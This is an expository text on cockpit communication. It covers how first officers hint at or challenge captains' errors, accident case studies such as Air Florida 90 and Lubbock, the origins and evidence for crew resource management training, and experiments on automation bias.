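Fischer, in *Cultural Variability in Crew Discourse*, reports experiments that she ran with Judith Orasanu of NASA. In one of their written scenarios, a captain is flying through cloud at 31,000 feet. The weather radar shows heavy rain 25 miles ahead, there are thunderstorms in the area, and the ride is already rough, but the captain keeps to his course. The first officer wants to avoid the storm and could say so in six ways, which the table lists from the most direct to the least. (A "return" is an echo on the radar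 screen.)

| Level | Wording | What it leaves to the captain |
|---|---|---|
| Command | "Turn 30° right." | Nothing |
| Crew obligation statement | "I think we need to deviate right about now." | How far to turn |
| Crew suggestion | "Let's go around the weather." | When to turn, and which way |
| Query | "Which direction would you like to deviate?" | Which way to turn, and whether to turn at all |
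| Preference | "I think it would be wise to turn left or right." | Whether to take the advice, and which way to turn |
| Hint | "That return at 25 miles looks mean." | What the first officer wants |

To act on the hint, the captain has to realise that it is more than a remark about the weather, agree that the storm is dangerous, and work out what to do.

Fischer and Orasanu gave eight scenarios like this to 157 pilots from three large US airlines and asked them to write down exactly what they would say. Captains were correcting a first officer, and first officers were correcting a captain. Captains used commands about three times as often as first officers did, and first officers used hints about three times as often as captains.

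Captains and first officers both spoke more directly when the danger was greater. Commands rose from 47 to 63 percent of captains' requests. Among first officers, the three most direct forms together rose from 24 to 47 percent, but hints remained the most common choice. In the dangerous scenarios, first officers also hinted more when the captain's mistake was highly embarrassing, so they were less direct about some of the errors that most needed correcting.

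The gap between the ranks was smaller among 376 pilots from three European countries. Female first officers hinted about as often as male ones, so gender does not explain the gap. Women of both ranks gave reasons more often than men with similar experience, in an average of 5.3 of their eight answers compared with 3.7.

### Which wording works best?

Fischer and Orasanu then asked 63 pilots to imagine they had made each mistake themselves, and to rate how well each wording would get them to correct it. Captains thought first officers would do better with crew obligation statements ("we need to"), preferences and hints than with commands or requests for permission. Even in the dangerous scenarios, pilots rated crew obligation statements above commands. They rated any wording as more effective when it included a reason, and no less direct. By these ratings, a first officer should say something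 like "we need to turn, there's a storm at 25 miles".

The good rating for hints is less convincing. Fischer and Orasanu defined the top score as "highly appropriate to the problem while maintaining a positive crew climate", so a captain could mark a command down for rudeness even if he would have obeyed it. The captains had also just read a description of their own mistake. A hint is easy to understand for someone who already knows what is wrong, but a captain who needs correcting often doesn't. Many of the first officers' hints were also quite precise, such as "I show you 15 kts slow", which leaves little room for misunderstanding.

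Evidence from real cockpits is less favourable to soft wording. *Crew Communications as a Factor in Aviation Accidents* (Goguen, Linde and Murphy, 1986) analysed 1,725 utterances from the transcripts of eight airline accidents and sorted requests and reports into four levels, from aggravated ("close that damn window right now") to highly mitigated (softened). Subordinates softened their requests more than captains did. Captains were less likely to approve a crew member's proposed action if it was softly worded, and softly worded new topics were more likely to get no reply.

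This doesn't prove that soft wording caused the failures. People may soften the proposals they are least sure of, and captains may be right to reject some of those. The test of proposals used only 62 utterances, and Goguen and colleagues deliberately chose accidents in which the crew had worked together badly.

They also found that crews spoke more directly in an emergency, but they counted an emergency as starting only once the whole crew, including the captain, was attending to it. The finding therefore doesn't cover a first officer who alone has seen the danger, and who may still be hinting.

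### Air Florida 90: a doubt without a request

One of the eight transcripts comes from Air Florida Flight 90, which crashed into the Potomac River in Washington on 13 January 1982. The aircraft had snow and ice on it, and a frozen indicator gave the crew a false reading of engine power. The captain had little experience of winter flying.

Fischer and Orasanu reprint the first officer's warnings. While the crew waited to leave, he pointed out hanging ice and called de-icing "a losing battle" that gave a false feeling of security. Later he suggested checking "those tops" again, presumably the tops of the wings, because the crew had been sitting there a while. The captain replied that he thought they would be going in a minute, but said nothing about the ice.

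During the take-off, the first officer noticed something wrong with the engine readings and asked, "That don't seem right, does it?" Three seconds later he said it was not right. "Yes, it is, there's 80," the captain answered. The first officer disagreed again, less firmly, but seven seconds later he said, "Ah, maybe it is." The captain called out "hundred and twenty", and the first officer said he didn't know.

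Fischer and Orasanu suggest that the first officer failed because he only hinted at a problem, which is largely fair. He contradicted the captain twice, once quite plainly, but he never named the instrument or asked to stop. The captain's "80" was probably the airspeed in knots, so the two men may not have been talking about the same reading. Saying "The engine readings look wrong, we need to stop" would have made both the problem and the request clear.

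The first officer may not have been sure enough to speak more directly. He said "Maybe it is", which suggests that he had begun to doubt his own judgement. Telling him to be more direct would have helped only if he had still believed he was right.

### Lubbock: a question, a refusal and silence

On 27 January 2009, an Empire Airlines cargo aircraft crashed short of the runway at Lubbock, Texas. The captain was seriously injured and the first officer had minor injuries, according to the NTSB's *Crash During Approach to Landing, Empire Airlines Flight 8284* (2011). Because both pilots survived, investigators could ask the first officer why she had stopped objecting, which is rarely possible after such an accident.

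The first officer was flying the approach in icing conditions when the flaps failed to extend properly. According to the Aviation Safety Network, the captain said "We have no flaps" at about 1,400 feet, roughly 90 seconds from the runway. Both pilots had learned to go around and use a checklist in this situation. Instead, the captain began trying to fix the flaps without discussing a plan, and neither pilot watched the airspeed closely enough. The stall warnings went off several times, which was another reason to go around.

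The first officer asked the captain whether she should go around, and he said no. At 700 feet he took the controls. At 500 feet the aircraft was descending at 2,050 feet a minute, and an automatic warning to pull up sounded. The NTSB thought the captain could probably still have avoided the crash by going around at once.

In the Flight Safety Foundation's account of the investigation, the first officer said asking was her way of proposing a go-around "without stepping on toes". When the captain refused, she trusted that he had a good reason. After he took over, she was still worried and felt she should have called for a go-around again, but she did not know why she had said nothing.

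Her trust had some basis. The Flight Safety Foundation notes elsewhere that the captain had 13,935 flight hours and she had 2,109, only 130 of them on that type of aircraft. He had flown in icing for 30 years, and colleagues called him a "guru". But his knowledge of icing didn't change what the stall warning meant, and she could hear it as well as he could.

Her question was also easy to misread. Other captains told investigators she had no trouble standing up for herself but asked a lot of questions about things she already knew how to do. A captain used to this could have taken "should I go around?" as another request for guidance. In Fischer and Orasanu's experiment, first officers asked permission in 57 percent of their statements about what they themselves would do. Captains rated such questions as one of the less effective phrasings.

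She was at the controls until 700 feet, so she could also have gone around without asking permission. By asking, she gave the captain the decision.

### First Air 6560: repeated warnings

On 20 August 2011, a First Air Boeing 737 hit a hill about a nautical mile east of the runway at Resolute Bay, in Arctic Canada, killing 12 of the 15 people aboard. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *TSB highlights worldwide problem with unstable approaches* (2014) used the accident to call for better communication between pilots.

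On the First Air flight, the compasses were wrong by 17 degrees, and the autopilot had changed mode without either pilot noticing. But the first officer noticed that the aircraft was off course. According to Canadian Aviator's *Cockpit Confusion Preceded First Air Crash*, he twice suggested abandoning the landing and grew more and more tense, but the captain either ignored or misunderstood him. A few seconds before impact, the first officer called the captain by name and said, "I don't like this." The crew started to go around two seconds before they hit the hill, according to Nunatsiaq News' *Investigators call First Air crash a “controlled flight into terrain”*.

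The first officer kept warning the captain and proposed the right action, so silence can't explain what happened. Clearer wording might have helped if the captain misunderstood him. "I don't like this" is only a hint, even when said so late and with the captain's name. Under a takeover rule like the one the FAA suggests, the first officer could have taken the controls after two challenges that brought no correction.

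### What 172 transcripts contain

Noort and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in a much larger sample. They collected English-language transcripts of 172 accidents between 1962 and 2018, involving airlines from 42 countries. Research assistants read 14,128 turns of conversation by captains, first officers and flight engineers. They counted a turn as speaking up if it raised a possible danger or expressed concern, but did not count routine checklist calls.

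The assistants then read the next three turns and scored how others responded: −1 if someone disagreed, 0 if nobody reacted, 1 if someone agreed aloud and 2 if someone acted immediately. The scoring involves some judgement. When Noort and colleagues used two of the transcripts to test how well coders agreed about speaking up, the coders scored 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement.

Somebody spoke up in all but two of the 172 accidents, and concerns made up about 14 percent of the conversation in an average transcript. The average response scored 0.89, close to spoken agreement. In 82 accidents, every response was favourable. In another 33, crew members repeatedly ignored or rejected concerns, and in three they did so once. These figures cover only 118 of the accidents, so they don't show how often crews listened well or badly overall.

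First officers and flight engineers spoke up less at airlines from countries where people more readily accept differences in power, but captains there did not listen noticeably worse. Junior crew also spoke up less in accidents where the captain listened poorly, though listening explained under 5 percent of the variation in how much they spoke up. This comparison is between whole transcripts, so it can't show that a captain's dismissal made anyone go quiet.

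Noort and colleagues also report that crews listened to juniors less than to captains, and that listening improved after the early 1980s. Both claims need rechecking because at least one number in each result must be wrong. The paper gives p-values of 0.002 and less than 0.001, but its test statistics would give about 0.25 and 0.2, which are not significant.

### Why captains discount a challenge

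A captain may dismiss a warning because the person giving it is inexperienced. *Are there two pilots in the cockpit?* (2018), an article from The Conversation, explains the First Air 6560 crash this way. The captain had often flown in the Arctic and thought the nearby magnetic pole was interfering with the instruments, while his first officer was new to the region. The captain's theory was reasonable, but he could have checked it.

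Speaking more forcefully does not always overcome this. According to Psych Safety's summary, Milanovich and colleagues warn that a senior person may take a junior's assertiveness as disrespect and learn nothing from it. They cite one case where it made the senior person more hostile. This may be why the captains in Fischer and Orasanu's study preferred "we need to" over a command.

Captains also become committed to a plan. At Tenerife, the captain accepted a reminder that delayed him briefly, but dismissed a question when acting on it would have meant stopping the take-off. At Houston in 1996, a Continental Airlines captain rejected his first officer's request to go around, although the airline's rules required it. Noort and colleagues describe a similar exchange on Aeroflot Flight 9981. The co-pilot said "let's go around", the captain asked why, and by the time he agreed it was too late.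 Asking why is normally good listening, but close to the ground it may be safer to go around first and discuss it afterwards.

Sometimes a busy captain hardly hears the warning. Before Kalitta Flight 808 stalled, the flight engineer twice mentioned the low airspeed, the second time telling the pilots to keep it up. Even that direct warning got no response, because the crew were looking for a strobe light. On TWA Flight 514, the captain was trying to see the ground while the first officer complained that the altimeter was jumping around and gave you a headache. The captain could easily have heard that as grumbling. According to the Aviation Safety Network, Canadian investigators thought the First Air captain was probably overloaded too, and so narrowly focused that he had lost sight of the overall situation.

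Finally, a captain may take silence for agreement. The article on First Air calls this *false-consensus bias*, the tendency to overestimate how many people share one's view. Subordinates make it worse by keeping criticism from powerful people, who then have less reason to suspect disagreement. At Lubbock, the captain heard one question and then nothing more about going around. He could easily have thought the matter was settled while the first officer was still worried.

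### Is silence the main problem?

Noort and colleagues conclude that silence can't be assumed to cause accidents, and that safety depends on better listening. Their evidence supports the first conclusion better than the second. Pilots do speak up before many accidents, and repeated warnings can fail, as they did on First Air 6560.

Somebody spoke up in 170 of 172 accidents, but that count includes concerns that captains raised themselves and mentions of any danger, however late, so it doesn't measure how often juniors challenged their captains. Before one military aircraft hit a flock of birds and 24 people died, the co-pilot said "lot of birds here" and the captain agreed, but there was too little time to act. A first officer could also mention the weather without challenging the captain's decision to land in it. The transcripts are therefore compatible with the NTSB's finding that first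 officers often left captains' worst decisions unchallenged.

The paper contrasts its result with an earlier estimate that people voice only about 44 percent of their safety concerns. The two figures measure different things, because the accident study would count a crew member as having spoken up even if they mentioned only one of ten worries.

Pilots also report staying silent on ordinary flights. The NTSB's Lubbock report cites a study of 249 British airline pilots, in which nearly 40 percent of first officers said they had failed more than once to tell a captain about a safety concern. Their reasons included avoiding conflict and deferring to the captain's experience. The survey is decades old and relies on memory, but pilots could report concerns they never voiced, which a transcript cannot show.

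The case for blaming poor listening has a similar weakness. In 82 accidents, every response was favourable, and that is more than twice the number of accidents with repeated poor listening. However, the scoring counts spoken agreement as favourable even if nothing changes. On Tower Air Flight 41, the first officer doubted that they could run the engines up properly before take-off, and the captain agreed and said they would do the best they could. The assistants scored this as a concern affirmed. Pandolfo, Reader and Gillespie (2025), in *Safety listening in high-risk situations*, make a more useful distinction. They count a response as effective if the listener acts on the concern or tries to make sense of it, and as ineffective if the listener dismisses it or only appears to engage.

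These studies can't show whether silence or poor listening causes more accidents. Like the NTSB's accident files, the transcripts leave out most successful checks, and they don't record worries that nobody mentioned. The two problems can also occur in the same accident. At Lubbock, the first officer fell silent after the captain's refusal, so the accident should be counted under both.

A co-signer can make the same mistake as the Lubbock first officer, who had the power to act but asked a question instead. "Are we comfortable with this payment?" is easy for a busy principal to answer with a yes, and the co-signer must then sign or argue. "The bank details don't match the contract, so I can't sign until we've called the supplier" gives a reason and a next step without requiring the principal to agree that anything is wrong.

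## What crew resource management teaches, and whether it works

At Lubbock, the first officer asked a question when she needed to state a problem, and the captain refused without finding out why she had asked. *Crew resource management* (CRM) is training that tries to correct both habits. It grew out of a simulator study and several accidents, most importantly a 1978 crash at Portland, Oregon.

### How the training began

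In *A simulator study of the interaction of pilot workload with errors* (1979), Ruffell Smith, working with NASA, watched crews fly a complete airline flight in a simulator at two levels of workload. The number of errors varied greatly between crews, and the average rose with workload. The increase was unrelated to the pilots' heart rates, so stress of that kind did not explain it. In 1981, Foushee and Manos reviewed the cockpit recordings from the study and found that crews who exchanged more information about the flight tended to make fewer errors. Crews in difficulty may have less time to talk, but the finding suggested that qualified pilots could fail because of how they worked together.

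United Airlines Flight 173 approached Portland on 28 December 1978 with 189 people aboard and the first officer flying. As the landing gear came down, the crew felt a thump, the aircraft swung to one side, and the lights for the main gear stayed off. The crew circled at 5,000 feet for about an hour while they checked the gear and prepared the passengers for a rough landing. The main gear was down and locked, but a broken switch kept the lights off. The aircraft ran out of fuel and crashed about six nautical miles from the airport, killing ten people.

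The exchanges in the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report United Airlines, Inc., McDonnell-Douglas DC-8-61, Portland, Oregon* (1979) include at least six mentions of fuel before the first engine failed. The FAA's *McDonnell Douglas DC-8-61* understates this when it says that, with one exception, the crew said little about fuel while they circled. At about 17:49, the captain and first officer agreed that they had 5,000 pounds of fuel left. When the captain then planned for another 15 minutes in the air, the flight engineer warned that this would "really run us low on fuel here". The captain told him to tell the company that they would land with about 4,000 pounds.

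That was impossible. The aircraft was burning about 220 pounds a minute, so 5,000 pounds would last less than 23 minutes, until about 18:12. If the crew landed at 18:05, as the captain intended, they would have roughly 1,500 pounds left. Nobody did this calculation aloud. When the engineer later reported "about three on the fuel and that's it", the captain said "Okay" and began discussing what to do if the gear collapsed. When the first officer told the captain they were about to lose an engine, the captain asked why.

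The NTSB put most of the blame on the captain for failing to monitor the fuel and respond to his crew. It also blamed the other two for either not fully understanding how critical the fuel was or not getting their concern across. The recording can't show which. The engineer may have known they were running out of time and hesitated to say so, or he may have watched the gauge without working out what it meant.

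United's operations manual, dated six months before the crash, already instructed anyone who noticed a departure from safe practice to tell the captain at once, so that he understood the situation. The engineer could have believed he had done this by reporting a number. The instruction was general, and it included neither wording to use nor a next step if the captain heard the warning and carried on.

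After the crash, the Board recommended that the FAA press airlines to train captains in participative management and other crew members in assertiveness. Within weeks, NASA held a workshop that drew 70 people from 32 organisations. NASA psychologists had already been studying cockpit communication for several years, and the accident hastened their work. United launched the first comprehensive course in 1981.

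### From personality to error

United's course borrowed from corporate management seminars, in which participants diagnosed their own leadership styles. *The Evolution of Crew Resource Management Training in Commercial Aviation* (Helmreich, Merritt and Wilhelm, 1999) describes how the training changed after some pilots dismissed the early courses as "charm school" and suspected an attempt to alter their personalities. Trainers turned to how crews brief, decide and divide work, and then included cabin crew and others outside the cockpit. By the late 1990s, many trainers had adopted *error management*, which assumes that every pilot makes mistakes. A crew tries to avoid errors, catch the ones that happen, and limit the harm from any they miss.

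The shift to error management makes it easier for a captain to accept a challenge from his first officer. He can see it as a colleague catching an ordinary error, whereas under the early approach he might have concluded that he had failed as a leader.

Regulators were slow to require CRM training. The FAA gave airlines until March 1998 to put their pilots through it. In *Human Factors* (1997), the US General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed how ten major airlines were preparing. Airlines could choose a newer scheme, the Advanced Qualification Program, in which examiners assessed teamwork together with flying skill. At the eight airlines that had joined the program, only about a third of crews had begun training under it.

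Inspectors had no standard for judging everyone else's CRM courses. One told the GAO that he had approved a course because the airline had a good safety record and "would probably establish a good program". Inspectors also saw a contradiction between CRM, which taught pilots to rely on their colleagues, and the older rules, which required each pilot to perform without relying on anyone else.

Later American rules were more specific. A 2013 rule made monitoring for errors a formal duty of the pilot who is not flying, and gave airlines until 2019 to train pilots in it. A 2020 rule required airlines to train captains in leadership and in mentoring junior pilots by 2023, which gives captains some of the responsibility for making it easy for junior pilots to object.

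### Raising a challenge step by step

A first officer whose only options are to hint or to seize the controls will usually hint, so trainers teach a series of steps in between. Robert Besco, a retired airline captain, proposed a widely used version in the 1990s called PACE, for probe, alert, challenge and emergency. The invented examples below show how the steps might have worked at Portland just after 17:50.

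| Step | Purpose | What the first officer could have said |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | To find out whether the captain has seen the problem | "How much fuel will we have when we land?" |
| Alert | To state the danger | "The tanks will be empty in about 20 minutes." |
| Challenge | To say what must happen | "Captain, we have to turn for the airport now." |
| Emergency | To remove the danger without waiting for agreement | "I'm turning for the airport." |

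The real crew kept repeating the first of these steps. The first officer asked about fuel three times, and the engineer's warning came close to an alert, but nobody told the captain to head for the runway. The first officer was already flying the plane, so he would not have needed to take the controls from the captain.

A pilot can skip steps when time is short. At Tenerife, the flight engineer had about 12 seconds after the captain's answer, and going through the steps in order would have taken most of that time.

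The rule that two unanswered challenges justify taking control sets in advance the point at which a first officer can do so. The first officer does not have to work out whether the captain is ill, overloaded or stubborn, and can later cite company policy as the reason for intervening. But a captain who is awake will usually answer. If "it's fine" counts as an answer, he can keep dismissing challenges until the plane crashes, which is why the FAA's suggested version also covers challenges that bring no correction.

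Taking control can also be dangerous. Albright cites Southwest Airlines Flight 345 in 2013, when a captain took the aircraft from her first officer just above the runway and it hit the ground nose first. An early challenge leaves time for a calm handover or a go-around, so one aim of escalation is to avoid a late struggle for the controls.

### Calls and go-arounds

Standard calls such as "one dot high" mean the monitoring pilot doesn't have to find words for a criticism. Some routines also require both pilots to act. In a procedure the GAO describes, the pilot who changes the altitude setting announces it and keeps pointing at the display until the other pilot points to it too and repeats the figure. The other pilot can't agree just by staying silent, though they can still point and repeat the figure absent-mindedly.

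Many airlines apply the same idea to abandoning a landing. Either pilot may call "go around", the pilot flying must comply, and the company does not punish anyone for the decision. Under such a policy, the Lubbock first officer would not have needed to ask permission. The crew would have climbed away first and discussed the flaps afterwards, when they had more time and height.

Yet crews still go around from only about 3 percent of unstable approaches, and the UK Civil Aviation Authority was still warning in 2026 about crews who continue. A promise not to punish crews for going around removes one reason to continue, but it doesn't help when both pilots think the landing will work out or consider the limits unrealistic, as many did in the surveys by Blajev and Curtis. If an airline never asks why a crew continued an unstable approach, only crews who go around have to explain their decision.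 Managers could reverse this by accepting every go-around without question and following up on landings that should have been go-arounds.

Some airlines, including British Airways, have used a *monitored approach* in poor weather. The first officer flies down on instruments while the captain watches and looks for the runway. The captain takes over and lands if he sees it in time; otherwise, the first officer goes around. Nobody has to persuade the captain to stop, because the approach ends in a go-around unless he decides to land.

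### What captains can do

CRM training teaches captains to invite objections before they need them. A captain might say in the briefing that he has not flown into this airport for a year and wants to hear about anything odd. When he wants an independent opinion, he should ask for it before giving his own, since Fabre's student pilots moved towards the captain's choice once they knew it. He also has to respond well the first time someone corrects him, or the invitation will do little good.

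Captains may be bad judges of their own crew resource management (CRM). Albright once trained in a simulator with a retired airline captain who ordered him to shut down an engine immediately after take-off, although there was no sign of fire or severe damage. Albright politely suggested waiting until 1,500 feet, but the captain told him to do as he was told. When the instructor objected, the captain replied indignantly that for more than 25 years his first officers had called his CRM the best, though they had probably been telling him what he wanted to hear.

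A captain can also monitor while the first officer flies. In the NASA study by Dismukes and Berman, monitoring captains caught 27.9 percent of deviations and monitoring first officers caught 12.1 percent, so swapping roles might more than double the number caught. It also frees the captain from handling the aircraft while making decisions.

Having the first officer fly helps less when the captain's own decision is the problem, because the captain keeps authority over the flight. At Portland, the first officer was flying, but the captain still decided how long to circle. A first officer was also flying at Charlotte, North Carolina, in 1994, when the aircraft met windshear, a sudden change in the wind. According to the GAO's summary of the investigation, the captain became disoriented and ordered the first officer to push the nose down. The first officer obeyed without question, and 37 people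 died.

### A moderate gradient

CRM courses do not usually try to make the two pilots equal, because somebody has to settle disagreements and in an emergency there may be no time for discussion. Albright's model for an authority gradient slightly steeper than flat is United Flight 1175, which lost an engine over the Pacific in 2018. The damaged engine caused drag that neither the manuals nor the pilots' training covered, and he credits the safe landing to a decisive captain and a crew who supported him.

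He has also seen what can happen when nobody is in charge. Two pilots in one of his flight departments disliked confrontation and put every decision to a vote. When they flew to Africa together, they did not have enough fuel for the next leg because each had assumed the other had arranged it. This resembles the social shirking that Sagan feared among guards. A captain who is clearly responsible for the fuel plan is less likely to assume someone else has made it, and the first officer then has a definite plan to check.

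These are an experienced pilot's stories, and nobody has measured the best authority gradient. It probably varies with the stage of the flight. While a crew is planning, hearing a junior pilot's idea takes little time, so the gradient can be almost flat. During an engine fire, the captain needs quick obedience. Even then, a first officer who sees the captain reaching for the wrong engine's controls has to be able to say "stop", so a steeper gradient should limit debate but never warnings of immediate danger.

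### Does the training change what crews do?

Researchers usually assess training at four levels: whether participants liked it, whether they learned anything or changed their attitudes, whether they behave differently at work, and whether the organisation gets better results. The evidence on CRM is more limited at each successive level.

In 2001, Salas, Burke, Bowers and Wilson reviewed 58 published accounts of CRM training in aviation. Pilots generally liked the training, learned from it and behaved more as the trainers wanted, but the review could not establish whether it made flying safer. Salas, Wilson, Burke and Wightman updated the review in 2006 with 28 more accounts, including some from medicine, shipping and other industries. Trainees still generally liked the training, but the results for learning and behaviour were mixed, and the effect on safety was still unknown.

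In a 2008 meta-analysis of 16 evaluations, O'Connor and colleagues found large effects on attitudes and behaviour and a medium effect on knowledge. This is encouraging, but 16 is a small number, and researchers with disappointing results may not have published them.

The attitude results deserve the least weight, because after two days of hearing that first officers should speak up, a pilot knows which answers the questionnaire is looking for. Similarly, nearly everyone who only heard a description of the experiment by Hofling's team expected to refuse the overdose. Observed behaviour is better evidence, but pilots in a simulator usually know that somebody is assessing their teamwork. They may apply their training there and return to old habits on an ordinary flight with a difficult captain.

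Helmreich, Merritt and Wilhelm report that pilots accepted the basic ideas less readily several years after their first course, even when they had attended refreshers. A small minority rejected the training from the start, and some of them came out less favourable to its ideas than they went in. This minority matters because the captains most likely to reject a course on listening may be the ones whose first officers most need them to listen, and an average improvement in attitudes would hide them.

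### Why accident rates can't settle the question

Airline accidents became rarer in the decades when CRM spread, but so much else changed that nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the training. Airlines installed equipment that warns crews about high ground and nearby aircraft. Engines became more reliable, simulators more realistic and navigation more accurate. Once regulators made CRM compulsory, researchers also had no large group of untrained airline crews for comparison.

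GAO auditors examined 169 accidents at the ten largest American airlines from 1983 to 1995. Pilots' performance contributed to about 30 percent of them, and in about 15 accidents the crew had not followed CRM principles. These failures appeared in half of the accidents in which someone died, which shows how much harm poor teamwork might do. The auditors did not compare trained crews with untrained ones, so their figures cannot show whether CRM training reduces that harm, although they are sometimes treated as evidence about the training.

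Such a comparison would be hard because accidents are rare. Fifteen in 13 years is little more than one a year. Suppose that training halved the rate, so that about three accidents happened in the next five years instead of about six. Even if the training did nothing, chance would produce three or fewer in about one in six five-year periods, so an airline would learn almost nothing from its own record alone.

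Another way to test the training is to measure how well crews work together. In 1997, the FAA told the GAO that scientists had not yet developed valid and reliable criteria for this. The GAO's auditors replied that the FAA first needed to find out what airlines were teaching and whether pilots had mastered it. European researchers have since developed NOTECHS, a system for rating pilots' teamwork and decisions. But a good rating shows only that a crew behaved as trainers think it should, and researchers still have to show that such crews have fewer accidents.

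CRM probably helps, though the size of the benefit is unknown. It changes behaviour that contributes to accidents, at least when crews are being observed, and it costs little compared with a crash. Becker and Ayton found teamwork problems in most of the accidents and incidents they studied, but this doesn't prove that the training failed, since they did not study the flights on which a challenge worked.

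### Kathmandu, 2018

US-Bangla Airlines Flight 211 crashed beside the runway at Kathmandu, Nepal, on 12 March 2018, killing 51 of the 71 people aboard. The Dutch aviation site Up in the Sky presents the accident as a failure of CRM under a steep authority gradient. The cockpit recording supports this view, but the captain was also unfit to fly.

The captain had insulted the airline's staff before leaving Dhaka. During the flight he said that he had not slept the night before and had cried a great deal, and he kept talking about a personal conflict, even at critical moments. When the first officer held the power levers on the approach, he told her that he was the pilot flying and called her an idiot.

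She noticed several of the problems. According to Up in the Sky, she warned him that the aircraft was not yet set up correctly for landing, and she pointed out its speed and height. She usually called him "sir", including in her last recorded words, "Sir! Sir!", and seemed reluctant to contradict him firmly. He reassured her, and at one point he admitted a mistake and said it could happen because he had been talking to her. He then kept searching for the runway while automatic warnings continued about the ground, the rate of descent and the angle of bank.

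Nepal's investigators gave the probable cause as disorientation and a complete loss of situational awareness. Among the contributing factors, they listed the captain's stress and lack of sleep separately from the very steep authority gradient between the two pilots. They also found that the crew had not fully briefed the approach, so the first officer had no agreed plan to check the captain's actions against.

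The captain's condition explains why he flew so badly, and probably why he took in so little of what the first officer told him. Deference may explain why she did not call for a go-around or take over. Her polite warnings might have been enough if the captain had been rested. Even a bolder first officer would have been flying with a disoriented captain, who might have fought her for the controls close to the ground.

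The safest time to stop him was before take-off. Several people in Dhaka had seen or heard how he was behaving, and any of them could have asked whether he was fit to fly. The investigators recommended that airlines monitor the mental state of their crews more closely and not roster people who are stressed, exhausted or emotionally upset.

An airline can't depend on tired pilots to come forward. Up in the Sky cites a European Cockpit Association survey of more than 7,200 pilots, in which nearly a quarter said they usually fly when tired enough to report unfit, and gave fear of management's reaction as one reason. Tired pilots may have been more likely to respond, so the true share could be lower. But the same fear that keeps a first officer from challenging a captain can evidently keep a pilot from reporting his own fatigue.

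### Does national culture explain it?

Some writers attribute deference in the cockpit to nationality. The usual measure is *power distance*, psychologist Geert Hofstede's term for how far people in a society accept unequal power. In *Outliers* (2008), Malcolm Gladwell applied it to Korean Air. He reported that the airline lost 4.79 aircraft per million departures between 1988 and 1998, compared with 0.27 for United. He argued that Korean habits of deference and indirect speech were a large part of the reason.

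His main example is Korean Air Flight 801, which hit a hill at Guam in 1997, killing more than 220 people. The NTSB's findings support part of his case. It blamed the captain for briefing and flying the approach badly, and the first officer and flight engineer for failing to monitor and cross-check him. But it listed the captain's fatigue and the airline's inadequate training as contributing factors, and did not mention national culture in the probable cause. The first officer called for the crew to abandon the landing about six seconds before impact, and the captain agreed, but it was too late. Even a crew with no authority gradient would have had little time to respond.

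The blog *Ask a Korean!* criticized Gladwell's chapter in 2013. It argued that Gladwell had quoted the cockpit transcript selectively, and that remarks he presented as timid hints read differently in context. It also objected to explaining crashes by culture when the airline is Asian and by individual mistakes when it is Western. That objection has some merit, since the crews at Portland, Lubbock and Washington were American, and few people blame American culture for those crashes.

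Gladwell accepts that Korean pilots could change. He credits Korean Air's recovery largely to David Greenberg, a Delta Air Lines executive who took over flight operations in 2000 and insisted on fluent English, which has fewer built-in markers of rank than Korean. But the airline also hired an outside company to train its pilots and changed how it chose and promoted them, so nobody can isolate the effect of speaking English. Korean Air went more than two decades after December 1999 without a fatal crash, and Korean society cannot have changed enough in a year or two to explain such a sudden improvement.

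Culture may still have some influence, since junior crew from countries with greater power distance spoke up less in Noort and colleagues' transcripts. But this average difference predicts little about a particular pair of pilots. Rank also matters within a single country, as it did among Fischer and Orasanu's American pilots.

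## Crews who trusted the cockpit's automation

Pilots can fail to question a computer, just as they can fail to question a captain. *Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on an automated system instead of checking, and it can lead to two kinds of error. An *error of commission* is following the system's wrong advice, as when a pilot shuts down a healthy engine because a screen shows a fire message. An *error of omission* is missing a problem the system didn't flag, as when a pilot overlooks falling oil pressure because no alarm sounded. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, trace both errors to people using automated cues as a shortcut instead of looking carefully for information.

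A first officer who disagrees with a captain may get a bad review, but has little to fear from disagreeing with a computer. Experiments with automation therefore show how well people check when that fear is mostly absent.

### Wrong prompts and missing prompts

Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes an experiment with 80 students on a simple flight simulator. Each student had to keep a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, and press a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on a map or a gauge went into the red. Half the students had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. They knew that the gauges and map were always right and that the aid sometimes wasn't. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave the wrong instruction for another six.

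| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Share missed of the six events the aid failed to announce | 41% | 3% |
| Share followed of the six wrong instructions | 65% | No instructions given |
| Correct responses in all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Nearly a quarter of the students with the aid followed all six of its wrong instructions, and only one student followed none. The aid still improved the students' overall score because they did much better on the 88 events it handled correctly. Anyone judging by that score would conclude that the students were right to rely on the aid.

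The aid announced 94 percent of events, but the students thought it announced only about 81 percent, so overrating it does not explain why they relied on it. They also had gauges that were never wrong, so they were not deferring to a more accurate source, as a co-signer reasonably might. But looking at a gauge took attention away from the joystick, and students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges made more errors of both kinds.

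Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) suggests that people may also treat a computer as an authority because they assume it is smarter than they are. A pilot who hasn't been following events closely may doubt himself before he doubts the machine. Disagreeing with a computer would then feel fairly similar to disagreeing with a captain.

### Did a second person help?

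Skitka then compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs. In each pair, the "pilot" flew and pressed the buttons. The "co-pilot" helped monitor the display while working through 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties.

Across the whole experiment, crews missed 31 percent of the events that the aid failed to announce and followed 54 percent of its wrong instructions. A second person made no significant difference to either figure. If two people each missed 31 percent of events independently, both would miss the same event only about 10 percent of the time, so the pairs got little of the benefit that a second person could offer.

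The multiplication and the social shirking that Sagan feared among guards may each explain some of this. The co-pilots were also students new to the equipment. The result shows that adding a person isn't enough, but it doesn't show that a trained monitoring pilot with fewer distractions would be useless.

Students who were told only that they could check the aid followed 64 percent of its wrong instructions. Those told that they must check it followed 55 percent, which was not a significant improvement. A third group, who were told that they must check and were also taught about automation bias and how to avoid both errors, followed 43 percent. Adding the word "Verify" to every message on the screen had no effect.

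Explaining the bias did not reduce omissions, as Skitka, Mosier and Burdick also report in their published account of the experiment. This makes sense, because a wrong instruction gives a person something to check, but to catch an event the aid has missed, they have to keep watching when nothing seems to need their attention.

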